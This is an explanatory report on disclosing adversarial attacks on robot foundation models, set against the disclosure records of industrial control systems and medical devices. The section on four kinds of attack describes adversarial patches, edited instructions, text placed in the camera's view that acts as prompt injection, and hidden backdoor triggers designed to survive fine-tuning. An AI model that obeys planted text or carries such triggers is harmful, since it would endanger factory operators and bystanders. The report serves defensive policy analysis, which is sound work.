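# Disclosing Adversarial Attacks on Robot Foundation Models

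## Robot foundation models, the attacks on them and how coordinated disclosure works

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from broad data and that robot makers then adapt to control many kinds of machine. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements. Companies are beginning to use these models outside the laboratory. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn is using one of them, NVIDIA's GR00T 2, to automate server production, that Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and that Nexuni is testing it on laundry.

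Researchers have found many adversarial attacks on robot foundation models. An adversarial attack is an input that makes a model behave wrongly without a break-in to the computer that runs it. Even a printed pattern lying on a table can make a model misbehave. Whoever finds an attack has to decide whom to tell and when. Software companies and makers of industrial control systems (the computers and controllers that run power stations, waterworks and factories) have an established practice for flaws in their products called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, and publication follows at an agreed time. Whether this practice suits robot models depends a good deal on how the models work and how they spread between companies.

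### From image and instruction to movement

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of modern VLAs. The first is the visual encoder, which divides each camera image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers representing how it looks. Developers rarely train an encoder from scratch. They take an existing one, such as CLIP or SigLIP, which were trained on enormous collections of captioned images, and freeze it or adjust it only lightly during robot training.

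The next component is the language backbone, a large language model of the kind used in chatbots. A small adapter converts the encoder's numbers into the form the language model uses for words, so the network processes the picture and the instruction together. Many models also take in the robot's own state, such as the positions and speeds of its joints.

The last part, the action decoder, turns the result into motor commands. Some decoders divide the range of each movement into numbered steps and select them one at a time, much as a chatbot generates words. Others produce all the numbers of a movement in a single pass. A newer method, flow matching, turns random noise into a smooth motion over a few rounds. Many VLAs output a short sequence of future movements at once, which the robot carries out before the model processes a new observation.

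In mathematical terms, a VLA is a conditional probability distribution,

π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l),

which gives the probability of each possible action *a* at time *t*, given everything the cameras and joint sensors have recorded up to then (*o*) and the instruction (*l*). The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which training sets. For most VLAs the training method is behaviour cloning: people demonstrate tasks, usually by steering a robot remotely, and the training program adjusts θ so that the model assigns a higher probability to what the demonstrators did. The quantity to minimise is the sum of −log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l) over all the demonstrated actions. This objective rewards imitation and contains nothing about how to treat a strange object that never appeared in a demonstration.

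GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA (2026) released in April, is a fairly typical example. A vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into a coarse plan, and a second network combines that plan with the robot's current state and refines it into motor commands. The robot's software sends an observation to the model, receives an action, carries it out and sends the next observation. A misleading object that stays in view is therefore part of every observation the model processes, and Li and colleagues warn that a single perception error can cascade through a long sequence of actions.

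### One base model, many robots

The encoder and the backbone first learn from web data, and the combined model then learns from robot demonstrations, often from many different machines. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot from 21 institutions. This training produces a base model. A robot maker, or an integrator that installs robots for others, then records demonstrations on its own machine and trains the base model a little further. Each round of this further training produces a fine-tuned model with its own copy of the parameters.

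The second round of training uses far less data than the first. Physical Intelligence (2025), an American start-up, found that between 1 and 20 hours of data were enough to fine-tune its π0 model for a variety of tasks. According to *openpi*, the company's public repository for the model, the base versions were trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, so the integrator adds at most 0.2% as much. More recent models need still less. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's on-device model typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, and Docca reports an average success rate of 95% for GR00T 2 across 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each. It seems reasonable to expect that a robot fine-tuned on so little data has kept most of the base model's behaviour, including its flaws, though only a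 test on that robot can show whether it has.

Four model families matter most here, and they differ in who can obtain their parameters, or weights. Weights are open if anyone can download them.

**π0 and its successors.** Physical Intelligence announced π0 in October 2024 and released its weights in February 2025. The openpi repository also offers π0-FAST, which generates movements the way a language model generates words, and the later π0.5. The company introduced π0.7 in April 2026, and the paper *π0.7* (2026) describes tests on several robot platforms. Since 13 October 2026, the company has offered its latest models through a beta cloud service where customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run it remotely on their own robots.

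**GR00T.** NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 has open weights and a licence that permits commercial use, and NVIDIA validated it on robots from several manufacturers, including Unitree's G1 humanoid. NVIDIA presented its successor, GR00T 2, on 9 November 2026 and calls it a "world action model" rather than a VLA. A VLA predicts the robot's actions, while GR00T 2 predicts the actions and the coming camera images together, according to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. NVIDIA planned to release the weights in December 2026 and had not stated the licence as of 18 November, according to Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*.

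**OpenVLA** is an open model with 7 billion parameters. It is older and less capable than the others, but researchers can freely examine its internals, and attack studies often target it.

Google DeepMind released the second generation of **Gemini Robotics** on 30 July 2026. Its weights are not open. Early-access partners can use the VLA and the smaller on-device version. The public can use only a companion model that reasons and plans but relies on the VLA for motor commands.

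Some of these families are built on related models. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that π0.7 builds on Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) names Gemma as the foundation of the on-device model. The two may use different versions of Gemma, but competitors' robots can still share an ancestor one level below the base model, and a customer who buys the finished machine would have little reason to know it.

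A company that releases a model with open weights may also not know which factories are running it. If the company ran the model in the cloud instead, it would have a list of customers and could replace the model for all of them at once.

### Four kinds of attack

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, distinguish attacks by what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to the input will disturb the output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only how the model responds. When a model's weights are public, anyone with a suitable computer can prepare a white-box attack in private, without access to the victim's robot until they use the attack.

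An **adversarial patch** is a printed or displayed image that disrupts the model when the camera sees it. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) placed a small, colourful patch in the camera's view and cut success on a suite of simulated tasks by up to 100%. One version of the attack destabilises the robot's movements, and another steers the arm along a path the attacker chooses. The team also carried out the attack in physical settings, but there is some dispute over how well flat patches work outside simulation. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), a paper on a rival kind of attack, argues that an earlier flat-patch attack fails in real deployments when the viewing angle changes.

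**Altered instructions** are commands in which an attacker has changed a few characters or words so that the robot fails at the task or performs it differently. *SABER*, a study of automatically generated edits, tested six VLAs on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. Small, plausible edits lowered task success by 20.6%, lengthened the robots' action sequences by 55% and raised constraint violations by 33%. The rise in violations may be the most worrying result for a factory, because a robot that breaks a rule while finishing its job is harder to notice than one that stops.

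**Text placed in the scene** reaches the model through the camera. The model treats writing on a sign, label or screen as if it were relevant to the task. This works because the language backbone processes images and instructions together. Li and colleagues point out that a VLA inherits its language model's weaknesses, including prompt injection, in which planted text overrides the user's instructions. Yan and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which "visual prompt interference" made robots significantly less accurate at handling objects.

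**Hidden triggers**, also called backdoors, are planted by tampering with the training data or the model itself. The finished model behaves normally until a particular object or signal appears, then does what the attacker intended. An integrator that downloads a tampered base model could unknowingly install the trigger in its robots. Ordinary fine-tuning offered some protection against the first triggers of this kind because the user's clean data rapidly overwrote them, according to *Inject Once Survive Later*. That paper's own triggers are designed to survive fine-tuning.

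### An ordinary disclosure, from report to advisory

Suppose a security researcher discovers that the settings page on a conventional factory robot's controller accepts commands from anyone on the local network, because the programmers left out a login check. The researcher is the finder, the company that makes the controller is the vendor, and the factories that run the robot are the operators.

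The finder writes privately to the vendor, describing the flaw, the affected version and the steps that reproduce it. A well-prepared vendor has published a policy that explains where to send such a report and what will happen next. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* recommends publishing such a policy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this guidance on 15 July 2026 with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. After the report is sent, those who know about the flaw keep it secret for a period called the embargo, so that the vendor can prepare a remedy before potential attackers learn of the problem.

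When a vendor does not answer, some finders warn it and publish anyway, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* acknowledges. They can also turn to a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and the companies affected. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is one coordinator. CISA is another, and its programme covers industrial control systems and medical devices as well as ordinary information technology. CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts the report, it tries to reach the vendor. It plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt, which gives the vendor a reason to reply, but it may negotiate another date with the finder.

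The vendor or the coordinator then checks the report. For CISA, this means establishing whether the vulnerability is real and whether the finder's claims are accurate. In the example, an engineer confirms the flaw within minutes by opening the settings page without a password and changing a speed limit. The vendor then writes and tests a patch, which is a correction to the program. According to Open Charge Alliance's slides on CISA's procedure, *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), the analyst asks the finder to confirm that the patch works when possible, and a testing laboratory can step in if either the finder or the vendor stops cooperating. Whoever sets the publication date also allows time for operators to install the patch.

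Then somebody drafts the advisory, a public notice of the affected products, the risk and what users should do. Under CISA's procedure, both the finder and the vendor review the draft before CISA publishes it on its website. The vendor and finder typically publish their own accounts at the same time. Publication ends the embargo, but CERT/CC counts deployment, when operators apply the remedy to their own machines, as the last phase of the process. Until then, the factory's controller is as vulnerable as before, and attackers can also read the advisory.

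Nearly every advisory carries two labels. The first is a CVE number, which identifies a known software or hardware vulnerability in a public numbering system. Vendors, factory security teams and scanning programs can use it to refer to the same flaw. The coordinator or vendor may assign the number at any time during the process, and the public record is published when the flaw becomes public. The CISA guidance defines a vulnerability for this purpose as an exploitable weakness in "software, hardware, or configuration". Whether that definition covers a model's reaction to a printed image is a separate question.

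The second label is a CVSS score, which measures severity from 0 to 10. A formula calculates it from an analyst's answers to a fixed set of questions: whether an attacker can work over a network or must touch the device, whether the attack requires a password or a user's mistake, and how badly it damages confidentiality, the integrity of data and commands, and availability. Under version 3.1 of the standard, a missing login check that gives anyone on the network complete control of a device scores 9.8, or critical. If the same attack required physical access to the device, it would score 6.8, or medium. Operators with hundreds of machines use these scores to decide what to repair first.

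### The missing login check and the printed patch

The login flaw is in a specific place in the code, where a check is missing. A programmer can add the check and confirm that the page now blocks unauthorized users. The vendor needs to write the update only once, and it removes the flaw from every controller that receives it.

An adversarial patch exploits what the model has learned, so it can work even when the software around the model has no bugs. Training left the network with strong responses to certain colours and shapes that a person would ignore. Those responses depend on a great many parameters, so a programmer cannot remove them by correcting a single line of code. The developer can train the model further on images that contain the patch, which may well make that patch less effective, but an attacker who has the new weights can search for a different one. A guarantee against every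 patch of a given size would be much better, but Li and colleagues list certified robustness of this general sort, for whole sequences of robot movements, among the field's open problems.

A repair to the base model would not reach the robots automatically, because each integrator has its own fine-tuned copy. To benefit, an integrator would have to fine-tune the new base model on its own data and test its robot again. The weakness may also be in a component that many companies use. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the common visual encoders as shared components whose vulnerabilities spread to all the systems built on them. The finder then has to warn everyone affected, because companies that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this in a survey of twelve reporting systems.

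The contrast has exceptions. If a tampered file on a public site contains a hidden trigger, the site can withdraw the file and the developer can supply a clean one, much as with ordinary software. A developer that runs its model in the cloud can replace it for every customer overnight. Operators can nearly always add a compensating control, a measure that lowers the risk without removing the flaw, such as a lower speed limit or a barrier that keeps strangers' objects out of the camera's view. But for a patch attack on an open model that many integrators have already fine-tuned, there may be no update to wait for. The finder would then have to choose an end date for the embargo on some other basis than when a correction is ready, which is the basis available for the login flaw.

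## What coordinated disclosure has achieved in industrial control systems

The US government has published security advisories for industrial control systems since 2010, long enough to judge coordinated disclosure by its results. Vendors now publish far more about flaws in their products than they did in 2010, and operators can learn about risks that once stayed private. But operators install few of the fixes, and many industrial devices would remain open to attack even if operators installed every fix.

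### The rush of reports after Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by tampering with their Siemens controllers. Other researchers then looked for flaws in industrial equipment and found them easily. Tofino Security's *SCADA Security*, a blog post from a security vendor, calls the products "sitting ducks" because their designers had focused on reliability and safety, and many of the products had never been tested for security. Two researchers, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, spent 100 days of their free time examining industrial software, mostly the programs that show plant staff what a process is doing, and presented a long list of bugs at a conference in 2011.

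Many of these reports reached the Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, or ICS-CERT, a US government team whose work CISA has since taken over. In 2011, its first full year of advisories, the team published 67, covering 103 vulnerabilities, by the security company Forescout's count (2026). ICS-CERT wanted people who found vulnerabilities to keep them private until a patch was ready, but they often didn't. In its February 2012 newsletter, ICS-CERT (2012) thanked the researchers behind eleven recent advisories for using the coordinated process, but its own notes mark four of the eleven as "uncoordinated".

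### Project Basecamp

The best-known uncoordinated release came in January 2012 from Project Basecamp, which Dale Peterson's consultancy, Digital Bond, had organised for its annual S4 conference. Six researchers tested seven programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and start motors. The devices came from General Electric, Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation, Koyo and Schweitzer. The team left out Siemens, whose products had already received heavy scrutiny because of Stuxnet.

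Using standard techniques, the researchers could force some controllers to restart, which interrupted every process those controllers managed, and could knock others off the network. One attack gave the researcher a valid administrator login, which could be used to rewrite the controller's program. Rubén Santamarta found that he could stop a Rockwell controller's processor by misusing EtherNet/IP, the protocol it uses to communicate with other equipment. Digital Bond suspected that the same attack would work on other vendors' controllers that use the protocol.

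Digital Bond did not tell ICS-CERT in advance. It gave some of its consulting clients early notice, coordinated a small portion of the findings with vendors and disclosed most of the findings at the conference. It also worked with another security company, Rapid7, to turn the attacks into modules for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks. These modules let people disrupt an affected controller without understanding how it worked. The project also released plug-ins for a vulnerability scanner, which gave operators a less disruptive way to identify affected machines.

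ICS-CERT issued alerts for the affected products within days, but warned that the flaws would remain until the vendors produced upgrades. In the meantime, it advised operators to find out which controllers were reachable from the office network or the internet, restrict access to the controllers' web pages, and watch for unauthorised changes to logins and for attacks using the new Metasploit modules. Basecamp had told operators about a danger that vendors had left in place for years, but it had also increased that danger.

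### RuggedCom and the 45-day rule

Three months later, a dispute arose over RuggedCom, which made network equipment for harsh settings such as electrical substations. Its devices had a backdoor, a hidden login account that the company had built in. According to Smart Grid Security's *Another Disclosure, this time with ICS CERT's Blessing* (2012), the company was still unwilling to change anything when *Wired* published the story on 25 April 2012, but by 1 May it had promised to make and distribute a fix.

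This is only one case, and a promised fix may never be installed. But the company resisted until the story appeared and then promised a fix within six days, so publicity is by far the most likely explanation. *Wired* partly blamed customers for not demanding that vendors secure their products. If so, private reports alone would not have been very effective, because they put no pressure on a vendor whose customers did not know about the problem.

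Until then ICS-CERT had let vendors decide when a flaw became public, but it changed this policy later in 2012. Under the new rule, which Dale Peterson's *SCADA Vulnerabilities* reproduces, ICS-CERT may publish a flaw 45 days after first contacting the vendor if the vendor does not respond or will not set a reasonable timeframe for a fix, whether or not a patch or workaround exists. CERT/CC's default is also 45 days, but ICS-CERT decides case by case whether to publish.

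Peterson, who had criticised the old policy, approved of the new one because it left room for judgement. He thought 45 days would often be too short. His example was a flaw that nobody was exploiting and others would not easily find, where operators had no good compensating control and the vendor was working diligently on a fix. Publishing it at 45 days would help attackers more than it helped operators.

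Vendors were also changing their habits. In the same period, a group of them released a common framework for what a vendor's disclosure policy should contain. It also recommended that vendors tell customers about exceptionally dangerous flaws they had discovered themselves, even when no fix was available. Emerson, a maker of process-control equipment, came fairly close to this standard. A government assessment of its wireless products had found several weaknesses, including firmware updates without a digital signature to prove where they came from. Emerson wrote new firmware, presented the findings at a user meeting and encouraged customers to upgrade. Dale Peterson praised the company but noted that such openness was still rare in the industry.

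### The case against "responsible disclosure"

Dale Peterson raised a more basic objection on a panel at a meeting of the Industrial Control Systems Joint Working Group, a forum for government and industry. He argued that talk of "responsible disclosure" was a waste of time because the person who finds a flaw will do whatever they want with it. Even if everyone in the room had agreed on a process, it would have made no difference to Basecamp, since Digital Bond had found the flaws and decided how to release them.

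He wanted the effort to go into what he called "effective disclosure". No matter how a flaw comes to light, operators need to know how it works, what an attacker could do with it, and which mitigations and compensating controls are available. He thought the vendor had the main duty to explain this honestly, while ICS-CERT should pass the information to operators the vendor might not reach and supply plain facts when the vendor did not. He thought ICS-CERT had done the first and failed at the second.

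By his own account, he convinced few of those present. Most still wanted to persuade finders to follow an agreed process. ICS-CERT explained in its newsletter that an embargo ideally gives a vendor time to write a patch and users time to test and install it before the flaw becomes public. The team admitted that finders did not always cooperate, but it still considered coordination "a desirable goal" and reported excellent results where researchers and vendors had worked together.

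There was more agreement about workload. Peterson put the increase in reported industrial flaws at 753%, and doubted that government experts should spend time coordinating the disclosure of 76 bugs that Rios and McCorkle had found in free operator-screen software. Ernie Rakaczky of the vendor Invensys suggested that the government should know by now which systems were common in each sector and could set priorities accordingly. Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT said his team was already considering how to focus on the most serious cases.

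Peterson was right that nobody can force a finder to wait. But the process can still make a difference, because many finders would rather see a flaw fixed than cause a scandal, and a coordinator that is prepared to publish after 45 days gives them a reason not to go public alone. His position also suited a consultancy that had given its own clients early warning. Later evidence can test both sides' arguments. ICS-CERT's depends on vendors producing patches and operators installing them, while Peterson's depends on advisories containing information that operators can use.

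### Vendors publish more, and CISA covers less of it

The volume of disclosure has grown. Forescout counted 508 CISA advisories on industrial systems in 2025, covering 2,155 vulnerabilities. This was the first year with more than 500 advisories. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026), a press release from another security company, gives the increase over 2024 as 20%.

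Even so, an operator who reads only CISA's advisories now misses most of what vendors disclose. Forescout examined 6,737 vulnerabilities that 268 vendors and emergency response teams had published directly between January 2023 and January 2026. CISA had issued advisories for 40% of those from 2023, 58% of those from 2024, and only 22% of those from 2025. Three years are too few to establish a trend, but the share fell sharply in 2025 even though CISA's output reached a record that year. Vendors' own publishing has probably grown much faster than CISA's. Of the 2025 vulnerabilities without a CISA advisory, 61% were rated high or critical, and they came from 134 vendors.

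Part of the gap is deliberate. In January 2023 CISA announced that it would stop updating its advisories on Siemens products and direct readers to Siemens's own security team. Vendors in 2012 seldom announced flaws they had found themselves, so it is progress that a large vendor can now be the main source of information about its own products. Forescout has a commercial reason to stress the gap, since its products draw on vendors' advisories, but it also acknowledges the progress.

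Forescout attributes some of the improvement to regulation, above all the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which encourages vendors to set up a disclosure process and release patches. Some vendors still issue "silent patches", which fix a flaw without assigning it a CVE number, so operators have little reason to think the update is urgent.

### What the advisories contain

The most widely cited figures on advisory quality come from Dragos, which sells industrial security software and services and so benefits when customers distrust the free information. Dragos (2026) found that 26% of advisories in 2025 contained no patch or mitigation from the vendor. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a blog post on the same research, rounds this to 25% and adds that Dragos had to provide alternative mitigations for 52% of advisories. Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* reports that almost 30%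 of the vulnerabilities in CISA's industrial advisories had no patch or update.

Reid Wightman, who tested two of the controllers for Basecamp before joining Dragos, reviewed 163 advisories from 2017 and found no mitigation at all in 12% of them (Wightman, 2018, *Industrial Control Vulnerabilities*). If Dragos counted the same way in both years, the share has roughly doubled since then.

When a vendor refuses to cooperate, the 45-day rule produces an advisory without a fix. This is not always a failure of the process, because an operator who knows about an unfixed flaw can at least disconnect the machine. But the advisory has to give the operator some way to act. Wightman called advisories with neither a patch nor another mitigation "effectively useless", and found that 72% of the 2017 advisories offered no specific alternative to patching. He counted naming the network port an attacker would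 use as a specific alternative, since an administrator can quickly block a port, but did not count general advice to use firewalls and trusted networks.

Severity scores do little to help operators decide which flaws to address first. Dragos found errors in 25% of the CVSS scores it assessed from ICS-CERT and the US National Vulnerability Database, but its briefing for manufacturers gives 15%, so the true error rate is uncertain. According to the briefing, 64% of the corrections raised the severity, so an operator who relied on the published scores would have put off some of the worse flaws. Even accurate scores would not narrow the list much. In Forescout's analysis of the published scores, 82% of the 2025 advisories were high or critical, and the average score was 8.07 out of 10.

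Few of these flaws seem to need an urgent response. Dragos put 2% of the 2025 vulnerabilities in its "Now" category, which calls for immediate action (the figure in the blog post is 3%). Another 71% could wait until the next maintenance period or be handled with measures such as network barriers, and 27% would probably never need attention. EmberOT reached a similar conclusion after finding confirmed use by attackers for only 29 (1.3%) of 2,203 industrial vulnerabilities with high or critical scores in 2024 and 2025.

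That percentage is best read as a minimum, because most operators could not confirm an attack on a controller if one took place. Fewer than 10% of industrial networks have any monitoring, according to a trade-press article on the Dragos findings (Sivesind, 2026, *OT/ICS Report*). But even if the true percentage were several times higher, the great majority of severe-looking flaws would still have gone unused in attacks, and an operator who treated them all as emergencies would waste much production time.

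### Whether operators install the fixes

ICS-CERT's argument depends most on what operators do once a patch exists. Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, studied more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the internet. In the conference version, fewer than 30% had moved to a patched version within 60 days of a disclosure. The study's two published versions give different figures for this share, so the exact number is doubtful. There is less doubt about the explanation. Operators usually put off patches until a scheduled shutdown because an update that goes wrong could stop production.

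A later study, *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020), followed individual machines for longer and found even less patching. It used records from Shodan and Censys, two search engines that regularly scan the internet for connected devices. Siemens and Allen-Bradley controllers report a serial number when scanned, and most Tridium building controllers have a distinctive name that the owner chose. This let the researchers recognise the same machine from one scan to the next. They tracked more than 10,000 devices between December 2015 and March 2020 and recorded whether the firmware version ever changed.

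| Devices | At least one firmware update seen | Replaced during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens controllers | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Allen-Bradley controllers | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Tridium building controllers | 22.3% (Shodan) or 29.6% (Censys) | 5.7% |

Dodson and colleagues suggest that maintenance contracts may help explain the large gap between factory and building controllers. A building's contract may cover the whole system, so one contractor can install an update and test everything together. In a factory, the contractor may be responsible for a single machine and have no authority to test the rest of the line. Old equipment was only part of the problem, since the newest Tridium devices were also appearing on the open internet. Over 70% of the Tridium devices that Shodan found had firmware with a known critical flaw.

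Both studies are biased because they covered only devices reachable from the internet, and owners who leave controllers there may be less careful than most. Dodson and colleagues nevertheless expect a broadly similar pattern on closed networks, because those updates also have to pass through an integrator, an outside installer and a round of testing. They do not attribute the pattern entirely to negligence. A basic security appliance can cost as much as the controller it protects, and a small firm that has never heard of an attack on a plant like its own may reasonably decide against the expense.

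An embargo that lasted until most users had installed the patch would have to last for years. In practice, an embargo gives the vendor time to write a patch and gives the most diligent operators a head start. This is useful, but it falls considerably short of ICS-CERT's ideal.

### Attackers during and after the embargo

Attackers tend to move faster than operators. According to Sivesind, the median time from disclosure to a public exploit in 2025 was 24 days. This figure presumably covers only flaws for which someone published an exploit, and a public exploit is not itself an attack. But some groups do use them, including one that Dragos calls Azurite, which quickly adopts published demonstration code and takes advantage of the delay before organisations install patches. Azurite's behaviour is the best evidence in this record against releasing ready-made attacks as Basecamp did, at least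 for equipment that takes years to patch.

Keeping a flaw secret can also harm operators. In several investigations, Dragos found that attackers were already exploiting an unknown flaw and reported it to the vendor. Dragos then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure, over twice the 45 days of the 2012 rule, while attacks continued elsewhere. An embargo makes sense only while attackers do not know about the flaw, and in these cases it kept the information from other operators.

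SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026) reports that many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 involved no direct tampering with controllers. The attackers targeted the ordinary computers and login systems around them, and staff could no longer see or control the process. SANS, which trains security staff, blames most failures on poor monitoring rather than on unknown flaws. Even an excellent disclosure system for controllers would have prevented few of these incidents.

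### Flaws in the design

A patched device can also remain open to attack. Engineers designed most industrial protocols for private cables that no outsider could reach, so the protocols have no way to check who sent a command. Companies later ran the same protocols over ordinary networks, including the internet. As Dodson and colleagues explain, an attacker who can reach such a device may take control of it with correctly formed commands, without exploiting a bug. A vendor may fix a flaw in the controller's web page, but an attacker could still send the controller a command to stop.

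Wightman estimated that 64% of the patches for industrial flaws in 2017 did not fully remove the risk, because the products were insecure by design. The EtherNet/IP weakness from Basecamp was also a design issue, according to ICS-CERT, which said in 2012 that operators would have to manage it with compensating controls until it was resolved or each vendor dealt with it separately.

Old controllers are still in service. In late July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In the city of Braham, they disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) reports that a notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency named Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers. A MicroLogix was one of the seven devices the Basecamp team tested in 2012. The attackers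 need not have used anything from Basecamp, and they may not have needed a software flaw if anyone on the internet could reach the controllers. US agencies had already warned in April that Iran-linked groups were attacking Rockwell controllers on the internet, and *Censys finds 5,219 devices exposed to attacks by Iranian APTs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that 5,219 were then visible online.

These attacks also make a more reassuring result from 2020 out of date. Dodson and colleagues found hardly any criminal interest in industrial controllers that year. Their network of 120 decoy devices in 22 countries recorded about 80,000 interactions over one year. Only about 1,000 of the data packets it received were attempts to change how the equipment behaved, and all but nine of those came from variants of Mirai, a common program for hijacking household gadgets. Operators who left their controllers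 unpatched in those years mostly suffered no harm. Since then, politically motivated attackers have also begun to target controllers, and they do not need to make money from attacking a water plant.

When a controller is insecure by design, an advisory is most useful if it tells operators how to keep outsiders from reaching it. Wightman recommended network barriers that let only the plant's own workstations send commands to the controllers, and monitoring for commands that look abnormal. Operators can do both without waiting for the vendor or the next shutdown. Robot operators would need equally specific advice about an adversarial patch, for which there may also be no update.

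## What coordinated disclosure has achieved in medical devices, and how the two fields compare

ICS-CERT could publish a flaw against a vendor's wishes, but it could not make the vendor fix it. Medical device makers also have to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a device may be sold and can order a recall. The disclosure process is otherwise much the same. ICS-CERT, and later CISA, issued advisories on pumps and pacemakers as well as on factory controllers. Four cases between 2015 and 2025 suggest that a regulator can push vendors to act and give users firmer advice than a coordinator can, but not that it makes disclosure quick.

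### Hospira: advice to stop using a pump

Infusion pumps deliver drugs to hospital patients at a programmed dose. On 13 May 2015, the FDA warned hospitals about security flaws in two Hospira models, the LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5. According to *Cybersecurity*, the agency's web page of alerts, the FDA and Hospira learned of the flaws after an independent researcher had released information about them.

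Campus Safety's *FDA Urges Hospitals to Stop Using Pumps Due to Hacking Vulnerabilities* (2015) describes the same problems in another Hospira model, the Symbiq. Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could reach the pump through a hospital's network. The American Hospital Association (2015) told its members that an intruder could then control the pump and change the dose. On 31 July the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible. It knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

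The FDA's advice that hospitals get rid of a flawed pump was blunter than anything in the industrial record, where ICS-CERT told operators how to shield a flawed controller. But the advice cost Hospira little. According to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses*, the company had announced in May 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq for business reasons, and SecurityWeek reported that Hospira expected to have the pump off the market by the end of 2015. The FDA may have led some hospitals to stop using the pump sooner, but it did not cause the withdrawal.

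It is also unclear how many hospitals followed the advice. While hospitals looked for a replacement, Hospira offered them a software update that closed some of the pump's access ports. But other sellers were still offering Symbiq pumps, and Hospira would not say how many were in use, according to iHealthBeat's *FDA Urges Hospitals To Stop Using Hackable Medication Pump*.

### St. Jude: a flaw disclosed for profit

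Unlike a hospital pump, a pacemaker can only be replaced through surgery. In August 2016 Muddy Waters, a short seller that makes money when a company's share price falls, published a report on security flaws in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical. The security company MedSec had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters instead of using the coordinated process.

St. Jude disputed the report and sued for defamation in a federal court in Minnesota (The Washington Times, 2017). But the flaws were real, and on 9 January 2017 the FDA issued an alert about the implants and the Merlin@home transmitter, a bedside unit that sends data from the implant to the clinic. An attacker who altered the transmitter could use it to change the implant's commands, which could drain the battery or cause wrongly timed pacing or shocks (Fornell, 2017). St. Jude, which Abbott acquired that month, began distributing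 an update for the transmitter system.

The pacemaker fix took longer, with Abbott releasing new firmware on 29 August 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) notes that an outside security firm checked that the new version worked. An update for the company's implanted defibrillators followed in April 2018. Some defibrillators could not accept it, but doctors could turn off radio communication on those devices, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*.

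As with RuggedCom's network equipment, the company resisted in public and later produced a fix, so Muddy Waters could fairly claim to have got results. But RuggedCom promised its fix within days, and operators could put a barrier in front of its devices in the meantime. Pacemaker patients had heard that their implants were open to attack but could do very little about it for a year, and their doctors could often do no more. Slotwiner, Ray and colleagues (2020) write in *Cybersecurity of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* that the episode exposed how unprepared the medical community was to evaluate and manage it. The financial motive probably made this worse, because doctors had good reason to distrust a warning from a firm that stood to profit from alarm.

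### Whether to install the pacemaker update

The August 2017 update applied to about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that it took roughly three minutes but required a clinic visit. The FDA recommended that doctors discuss the benefits and risks with patients at their next regular visit and decide case by case whether to install it. It advised against replacing the pacemakers as a precaution.

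The caution had a basis in the update's risks. CSANZ's *Software upgrade info*, a notice for heart specialists in Australia and New Zealand, put the risk that a pacemaker would stop working altogether at 0.003%. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if all 465,000 American patients had received the update, whereas there was no known case of an attack on one. The device also switched to a simpler pacing mode during the update, which could cause symptoms in some patients. CSANZ advised doctors to check how much a patient depended on the pacemaker before updating it.

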